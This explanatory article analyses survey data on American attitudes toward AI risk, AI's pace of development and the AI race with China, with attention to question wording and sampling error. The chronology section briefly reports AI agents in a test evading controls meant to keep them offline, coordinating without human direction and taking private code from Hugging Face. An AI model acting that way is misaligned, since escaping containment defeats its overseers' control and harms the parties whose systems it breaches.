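# Concern about AI safety and the race to build AI: public and elite attitudes in the United States, China and Europe

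## Kinds of concern about AI and how surveys measure them

Concern about AI safety is worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because AI systems slip out of human control. In an October 2026 poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Leaders of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump had opposed this, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

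The 64% who think AI is moving too fast may differ in whether they fear for their jobs or for humanity's survival, whether they think about AI daily or only when a pollster asks, and whether they would accept slower growth in exchange for caution. Comparisons between the public and elites (the officials, legislators, executives and leading researchers with direct influence on AI), or between the United States, China and Europe, are misleading if they ignore these differences.

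### Four worries

The most concrete worry is about jobs and daily life. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked a similar question in March, and 70% expected fewer job opportunities.

Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, such as committing fraud, breaking into computers or building a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Extinction is the death of the whole human species, which a person might expect to result from misuse (such as an engineered pandemic) or from loss of control. These concerns overlap, and a respondent can hold all of them at once. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times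 said his main concern was job loss, including the loss of his own job, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

Pollsters sometimes ask about these worries separately. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing the harm (33%). It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These questions cover three of the four worries and give a rough measure of concern about daily life.

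More often, a single question covers several kinds of concern. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which about three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society". Both mass unemployment and a rogue AI system would count as such harm. Pew's best-known question is broader still, since it covers the increased use of AI "in daily life" without mentioning harm.

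### Agreement, salience and policy preference

Even a question about one precise harm can measure either whether people agree that the risk exists or what they want governments or companies to do about it. It can also measure salience, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Polls from 2023 allow an unusually clean comparison because several pollsters borrowed the same sentence.

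That sentence came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, which published a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov put the statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70% agreed with it. The figure comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, a press release by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissioned the survey and campaigns for regulation.

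Rethink Priorities, a think tank, had tested the same statement in early June and estimated that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed. It also estimated that 68% worried only a little or not at all, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. Because 59% and 68% add up to 127%, at least 27% of adults must have agreed that the risk of extinction from AI deserved to rank with nuclear war and also hardly worried about AI. The real overlap was probably larger.

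Other surveys from that year also suggest that AI was not a prominent public concern. In an April poll by Rethink Priorities, 42% of people chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and 4% chose AI. The research group AI Impacts reviewed the surveys available in 2023 and found that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. The AI Policy Institute conceded in a press release that AI was less salient than other topics.

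These findings are consistent, because a respondent can endorse a global priority without giving anything up, and can believe in a danger without worrying much about it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Earlier in 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that such an answer could mean that the respondent thinks the event is probable, thinks it would be terrible if it happened, or feels anxious about it. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way, and nearly half of that group were only "somewhat" concerned.

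Disagreement with the CAIS statement also needs careful interpretation, because people can object to its claim about extinction risk or to the priority it gives that risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorized the reasons that objectors gave. The most common was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of those accepted that it might pose other risks.

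Answers given as probabilities are also hard to interpret. In the June 2023 poll, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%, so the level of concern reported depends on which figure is used. Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what the percentages imply.

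Many more people supported restrictions on AI than worried much about it. In April 2023, 72% of adults worried little or not at all, yet 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research while 25% opposed it. People seem to want AI regulated as a routine precaution, much as they want aircraft inspected. These 2023 figures don't show whether the issue would affect how people vote in 2026.

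The same pattern appeared before ChatGPT, in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. About 84% of those who saw a statement that AI requires careful management agreed with it, according to GovAI's *Appendix B*. Even so, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Respondents also rated a random selection from 15 global risks for impact and for likelihood over ten years. They gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Natural disasters scored 69% and cyberattacks 68%. On impact, only a failure to address climate change scored lower than AI.

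### Question formats

The careful-management item was an agree/disagree question. A known weakness of this format is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, particularly when they have not thought about it before. A related problem arises when respondents rate goals one at a time. GovAI asked about the importance of 13 problems in governing AI, from surveillance to hiring bias. Respondents rated nearly all of them as important, and the average ratings were all within 0.15 of a point of one another. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults rated human control of AI as an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These ratings don't show which goal they would favor if the two conflicted.

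Forced-choice questions show which of two things matters more to people, but they can make people look indifferent to the other. Reuters/Ipsos, for example, had respondents choose between developing AI safely and responsibly (73%) and staying ahead of the rest of the world (23%). Similarly, Quinnipiac's 33% for autonomous agents could be misread as showing that only a third of Americans fear loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey from the same month that asked about each worry separately. It found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others. The worries rank in the same order in both polls, but only the separate questions show that a majority holds each worry.

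Small changes in how a survey describes AI can affect answers more than the question format does. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm; in April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and had offered fewer answer options. Rethink Priorities suspected that the description caused the difference but could not confirm it. But when GovAI randomly varied whether its statement about the need for careful management mentioned AI, robots or both, the answers barely changed.

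### Who answers

A probability panel is a group of regular respondents whom the pollster recruits at random from the whole population. Pew draws its American Trends Panel from a random sample of home addresses, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, and interviews some members by telephone. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) uses only responses from members of that panel. Recruitment is expensive and people can still refuse, but nobody can join by volunteering.

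An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. For its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities used Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and paid respondents about 76 cents for four minutes. It then used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and weighted the prediction for each combination of those traits by its share of the real population. Such corrections often work well, but they cannot fix differences that the traits miss. For example, people who fill in online questionnaires for pay may be more comfortable with technology than neighbours of the same age and party. Rethink Priorities tried weighting by internet use and got much the same results, though an online survey cannot reach the roughly 7% of adults who never go online. Weighting also doesn't help when respondents hold back their real opinions, which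 is a particular difficulty in China.

A larger sample does not correct for how respondents were selected. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) draws on 5,154 adults, more than Pew interviewed that summer, but they came from an opt-in source with quotas. Responses to the extinction statement show how much selection alone can change a result. Kestin and Soares report that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. They themselves put it to the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the 89 people who completed both of their surveys agreed before the talk began.

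### The margin of error

Random samples also differ from the population by luck, and the margin of error measures that luck. If a share p of n respondents gives some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The factor 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level, meaning that across many random samples, about 95 in 100 would give an estimate within the margin of error of the true share. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size n, halving it takes four times as many people.

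In June 2025 Pew found 50% of 5,023 adults more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. A year later it found 52% of 3,488. The formula gives:

- June 2025: 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 5,023) = 1.4 percentage points
- June 2026: 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488) = 1.7 percentage points

Both figures could be off, so the margin of error on the change between them is larger than the margin on either one. It is √(1.4² + 1.7²), or 2.2 points. Weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, makes the estimates less precise and widens the margin further. The design effect measures this loss of precision, and the margin is multiplied by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, which raises the margin for an even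 split from 2.7 points to 3.5, the same as for an unweighted sample of about 790 people. Pew's weighting has a smaller effect. Pew states a margin of 1.8 points for June 2026, compared with 1.7 before weighting is taken into account, and a similar adjustment raises the margin on the change from 2.2 points to about 2.3.

The rise from 50% to 52% is therefore within sampling error. The data are consistent with anything from a very slight fall to a rise of about 4 points.

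Sampling error can't explain the 15-point rise from 37% in November 2021. Even if Pew had interviewed only 1,000 people that year, the margin of error on the change would be about 4 points. The wording has also changed since 2021, when the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. But Pew got 38% when it asked the current version in December 2022, so the new wording is very unlikely to explain the increase.

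The margin-of-error formula strictly applies only to random samples. Opt-in pollsters also publish margins (±3.3 points for the AI Policy Institute's poll, ±2.5 for the CBS News poll), but these hold only if weighting has removed self-selection bias, which readers can't check from the margin itself.

### Chronology

GovAI ran its survey in 2018, four years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. The extinction statement followed in May 2023, and that November the British government hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park. Later summits met in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in which the models ran with reduced safeguards.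 They got around controls meant to keep them offline, coordinated without human direction, and downloaded private code from Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Pew had finished its June survey two weeks earlier, so the incident could not have affected its 52% figure. The Reuters/Ipsos, CBS News, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls of September and October came after the incident.

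## The American public, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results with the dates of the interviews:

| Interviews | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
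|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so few respondents can have known it well. Over the next seven and a half months the concerned share rose by 14 points, while the "equally" share fell by 10 and the excited share by 5. The concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. In June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face incident, it was still far higher than in 2021.

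Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five other surveys with random samples, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive answers about AI in every one. The share of positive answers depends heavily on the options offered. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle option, and only 9% gave a positive answer. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% said good while 55% said harm. In the most recent of the five surveys, Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026. Seventeen percent called AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2% called it "extremely good".

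### Age and party

Pew's national figure has barely moved since 2023 because changes in different age groups have cancelled each other out. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited was 31% in 2021, 42% in 2023 and 39% in August 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern dropped from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Concern among people aged 65 and over has hardly changed since 2023, and at 59% they remain the most concerned group.

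Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal since 2021. Republicans were more concerned that year, by 45% to 31%, and concern rose by about 15 points in both parties by 2023. Since then it has fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans and risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The change came mostly from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

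The change of president probably explains part of this. Concern among Democrats was still 46% in August 2024, under Joe Biden, and rose only after Donald Trump returned to office. Lack of confidence in the government followed a similar pattern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 54% in 2024. Among Republicans that share fell from 70% to 61%. But concern among Republicans had already slipped to 55% before the 2024 election, so the change of president can't explain all of it. Young adults lean Democratic, so the trends by age and party also overlap to an unknown extent.

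Older people are the most concerned about AI in daily life, but younger people are more pessimistic about its long-run effects. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In a June–July 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The survey included only 213 people under 30, but the 17-point gap is too large to attribute to sampling error.

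### The pace of development

In an AP-NORC poll reported on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Los Angeles Times version of the story gives no sample size, interview dates or earlier results, so readers can judge whether 64% is high only by comparing it with other pollsters' figures.

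The comparison gives no sign that concern about the pace of AI rose during 2026. In January, 6 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In February, a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In an early May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said too fast. The three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as undecided. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly. Some of the undecided would probably have chosen "about right" if Pew had made them pick, so opinion may well have been the same in February and October.

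The party gap on this question seems to have widened. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov "too fast". In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans gave that answer. Republicans may have become more relaxed over the summer as Trump argued against slowing down, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans. YouGov's poll of 18–21 September also found a wide gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans describing the risks of AI as very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

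The two pollsters also found different age patterns. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. In the YouGov poll, 28% of adults under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults. The different age bands may explain some of the conflict. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, and young respondents on such panels can be especially unreliable. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

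Republicans who are comfortable with the pace may still want the government to keep AI under control. According to the Los Angeles Times, most Democrats and most Republicans said keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were important goals. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. About half of all adults rated technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

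Neither party has gained much from these worries. Although 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. In an April Fox News poll (2026), 51% of registered voters said Democrats would do a better job and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, called the lack of partisan polarization on AI "particularly striking" (The Brighter Side of News, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*). The interviews for that survey took place in February and March, and the autumn polls suggest the parties have since moved further apart on how fast AI should be developed.

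### Sex, education and use of AI

Women are warier of AI than men are. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, most people in every group urged caution, but women were more likely than men to support a slower pace, and mothers more likely than fathers. Fox News reported that 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavorably in the April poll, about the same as Democrats (61%) and slightly below independents (64%).

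Women without degrees were among the most pessimistic groups in that poll, but graduates seem to worry more about work. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which half of college graduates used AI tools regularly and graduates were also the most worried about losing jobs to AI. The two polls don't really conflict. Chatbots are good at writing and analysis, which many graduates do for a living, so graduates can find the tools useful and still see them as a threat.

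Americans who use AI often are less pessimistic about it. In June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Views on regulation differed much less, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying the government had done too little.

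Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found a smaller gap between users and non-users. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that 46% of people who use AI weekly and 55% of those who never use it feared that it would harm the political process. These gaps don't prove that using AI makes people less afraid of it, because people who dislike AI are also less likely to use it.

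### What the concern is about

Annenberg's survey gives the best comparison of specific harms, because it asked in the same way about several areas of life. These are the results from June and July 2026:

| Effect of AI over the next 10 years on | Negative | Of which very negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 45% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 40% | 11% |
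| Employment and jobs | 58% | 32% | 12% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 28% | 12% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 31% | 15% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 25% | 29% |

Privacy ranks above jobs among Americans' concerns about AI, although journalists and politicians talk more about jobs. This result probably isn't limited to one survey, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. Americans are more optimistic about medical research. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on it and 16% a negative one.

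Americans are more worried about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. In the same spring survey, 29% of adults were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, half the share who expected it to harm employment in general. Many of the others were retired or otherwise out of work, but even among employed people the figure was only 41%, The Brighter Side of News reports. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar difference, with 40% expecting a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, compared with 31% and 23% for their own lives.

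Annenberg did not ask about loss of control, but a YouGov survey on technology in general suggests that this fear would rank well below the everyday harms. In that survey, 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about its effects on personal privacy, and 79% about its effects on children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, including 14% who were very concerned. The gap between loss of control and the everyday harms is probably smaller, because the question did not single out AI and extinction is a much more extreme outcome than a system escaping control.

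In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026). A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Jain's title, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, goes further than these results justify, because some of those voters may think that no politician can do anything about the risk.

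Chapman's 2026 survey asked 1,221 adults about their fears between 7 and 21 April. According to Gazzetta.gr, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third among all the fears in the survey, behind corrupt government officials (61.1%) and American involvement in a world war (58%). The fear that AI would harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. AI ranks much higher here than among voters' top issues because respondents could name as many fears as they liked. The 2026 edition was the first to ask about AI in this way, so AI's place in the top ten does not show that fear had grown.

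The ranking of policy goals differs from the ranking of expected harms, since AP-NORC's respondents rated human control of AI about as highly as protecting workers. Someone who thinks loss of control is less likely than job losses can reasonably give equal priority to preventing both, because loss of control could do far more damage and be much harder to undo.

### Explaining the rise

The timing suggests that bad experiences with AI products did not cause the main jump in concern. In 2023, only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If using it had caused the whole 14-point rise in concern, more than three-quarters of users would have had to turn against AI within a few months. By 2026 the share who used ChatGPT had reached 44%, although Pew had changed the question slightly, and overall concern was no higher than in 2023. NORC's *AI Adoption Report*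 (2026) found that AI use grew especially fast in 2025, when the share of adults who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% in April to 38% in November, but Pew's figure for concern barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026.

Most users also seem fairly satisfied. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Experience with chatbots might still explain part of the increase among young adults, who use them more than older people do. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

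News about AI fits the timing of the 2023 jump much better. Between Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, ChatGPT became famous and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Millions of people who had never used a chatbot heard that the people building AI considered it dangerous. No poll separates the effect of that coverage from the effects of other events in those months, so this explanation is an inference from the dates.

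News of AI systems behaving dangerously can't explain the 2023 jump, because the best-known incidents came three years later. It also seems to have had little effect on general attitudes in 2026. Quinnipiac asked the same question about whether AI would do more harm or more good before and after the Hugging Face incident. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and Quinnipiac described the results as little changed. YouGov ran a headline in September saying that concerns were rising quickly, but the more stable results come from random samples, so they deserve more weight.

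Broad questions may miss the effect of an incident, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. Across the two full samples, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond sampling error. People can evidently change their minds about one aspect of AI in four months without changing their overall view of it. News of the Hugging Face break-in could likewise have made people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their overall view. None of these polls included the same question about control both before and after July, so they can't show whether it did.

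Jobs are a better candidate for the changes since 2024. Pew asked both its concern question and its jobs question in August 2024 and June 2026, so the two can be compared group by group:

| Group | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 39% to 55% (+16) | 61% to 73% (+12) |
| Ages 30–49 | 47% to 51% (+4) | 66% to 74% (+8) |
| Ages 50–64 | 56% to 47% (−9) | 69% to 72% (+3) |
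| Ages 65 and over | 59% to 59% (0) | 58% to 63% (+5) |
| Democrats | 46% to 56% (+10) | 58% to 75% (+17) |
| Republicans | 55% to 49% (−6) | 70% to 68% (−2) |

Concern rose most in the groups whose expectations about jobs worsened most. The four age groups rank in the same order on both measures, as do the two parties. Gallup (2026) also found that expectations worsened more among young adults than among adults overall. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026 among adults aged 18 to 29, and from 73% to 79% among all adults.

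In a separate polling series, opinion also shifted before the 2026 incidents. In July 2025, 48% of registered voters thought AI programs such as ChatGPT were good for America and 28% thought they were bad, according to the Napolitan News Service (2025). By December the split was 41% to 40%, almost the same as in June 2023. Pew's yearly question shows no such rise and fall in favorable views, perhaps because it measures feelings about AI rather than opinions on whether AI is good for the country.

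The link with jobs is only a correlation across a handful of groups. Both answers could reflect a general turn against AI or, among Democrats, against an administration that has promoted it. Fear for jobs also does not fully explain the views of people aged 50 to 64, whose overall concern has fallen even though 72% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

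## Americans asked to choose between slowing down and staying ahead

The results of two polls from the same week of September 2026 seem to conflict on whether Americans want to win an AI race. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported by The Straits Times, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the CBS News poll, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely. But most also said the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China.

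YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, and Reuters/Ipsos finished its four-day online poll on 20 September. Their results differ mostly because they asked different questions. A shift in opinion can't explain the difference, because the two polling periods overlapped.

The 73% who put safety first did not necessarily support a slowdown, because safe development need not be slow. When Reuters/Ipsos also asked about a slowdown directly, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. So at least 18% of adults, about a quarter of those who put safety first, did not call a slowdown good. The poll's timing may have raised the 55% figure, since 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown.

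The same poll found that 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that change is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

### Ratings of a single goal

In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The question did not mention safety or cost. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. About half of the 43% chose "extremely", according to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026).

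Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate leading in AI as extremely or very important (54% to 34%). The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving those ratings, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

In the same survey, 36% of adults said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead, by 43% to 30%, but attached less importance to American leadership, so believing that the country is behind doesn't explain who wants it to lead.

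In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 8 in 10 adults rated human control of AI as highly important. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, close to Pew's 43%. At least about a quarter of adults must therefore have rated both goals highly.

Pollsters can also make the same ratings sound stronger or weaker depending on where they divide the scale. In spring 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave a rating of 6 or more, and concludes that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. About 45% of respondents gave a 9 or 10, almost the same as Pew's "extremely" and "very" combined. If Pew had also counted "somewhat important", its figure would have been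 77%. RAND and Pew probably measured much the same opinion but divided the scale at different points.

Large majorities can endorse competing goals when a poll question doesn't ask them to choose. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six months earlier, a poll by TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the firm Morning Consult found that 69% of registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI and might threaten America's long-term security (TechNet, 2025).

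### From ratings to a choice

One set of opinions can produce majorities for both safety and leadership. Suppose 100 adults fall into four groups. The numbers are invented, but the totals are close to those in the polls.

| Opinion | Adults | Rate safety highly | Rate US leadership highly | Pick safety when they must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals are highly important | 40 | 40 | 40 | 26 |
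| Only safety is | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only leadership is | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither is | 15 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 45 | 75 |

When people in the example rate each goal separately, 80 call safety highly important and 45 say the same of leadership, much as in the AP-NORC poll. When they have to choose, the 40 people who value both goals must pick one, even though they still value both. Of those 40, 26 pick safety, and the final split is 75 to 25 in favor of safety, much like the Reuters/Ipsos result.

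Now suppose a pollster asks the same 100 people whether the United States should lead in AI, yes or no. The 45 who rate leadership highly will say yes, and so will many who consider it only somewhat important. If 32 of that second group say yes, the total is 77. Since three-quarters of the 100 also put safety ahead of leadership, at least 52 people gave both answers, and they can do so without contradicting themselves.

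The CBS News result fits this pattern. People could say both that the United States must develop AI faster than China and that they wanted a slower pace, and many evidently did.

### Naming China

Reuters/Ipsos referred to "the rest of the world", while CBS News named China, a rival that many Americans distrust. Other forced-choice questions give some idea of how much naming China matters.

In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents preferred getting AI right, even if that meant slower progress, over developing it quickly despite the risk of mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). That question did not mention rival countries, but a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters did. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to manage potential risks to the country, and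 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It mentioned foreign competitors in the introduction to one question, then offered two approaches. The institute reports in *AI Toplines* (2026) that 69% favored more active safety review of advanced models, while 19% favored avoiding new review requirements and helping American companies develop AI quickly.

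Caution had a much smaller lead in a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43% saw limited regulation of AI companies as the bigger risk, while 33% saw more risk in strict regulation that might let countries like China lead the world in AI.

| Poll | Format | For caution | For speed or leadership | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Forced choice | Get AI right, even if slower: 77% | Develop AI rapidly despite errors: 23% | – |
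| Fox News, December 2025 | Forced choice | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% | – |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Choice of the bigger risk | Limited regulation is riskier: 43% | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is riskier: 33% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Forced choice | More safety review before release: 69% | No new review requirements, faster development: 19% | 12% |
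| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Forced choice | Safe and responsible development: 73% | Stay ahead of the rest of the world: 23% | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Rating of one goal | – | US leadership extremely or very important: 43% | – |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Separate ratings | Human control highly important: about 80% | Competing with China highly important: slightly under 50% | – |
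| CBS News, September 2026 | Separate questions | Slow down: most | Develop AI faster than China: most | – |

Some pollsters recorded many more undecided people than others, so the fairest comparison leaves out the undecided. Among the remaining respondents, 76% favored caution in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% in the Axios Harris poll, 78% in the AI Policy Institute poll and about 80% in the Fox News poll. The results barely differ even though some of the questions mentioned no rival and others named China, so naming China doesn't seem to reduce support for caution much.

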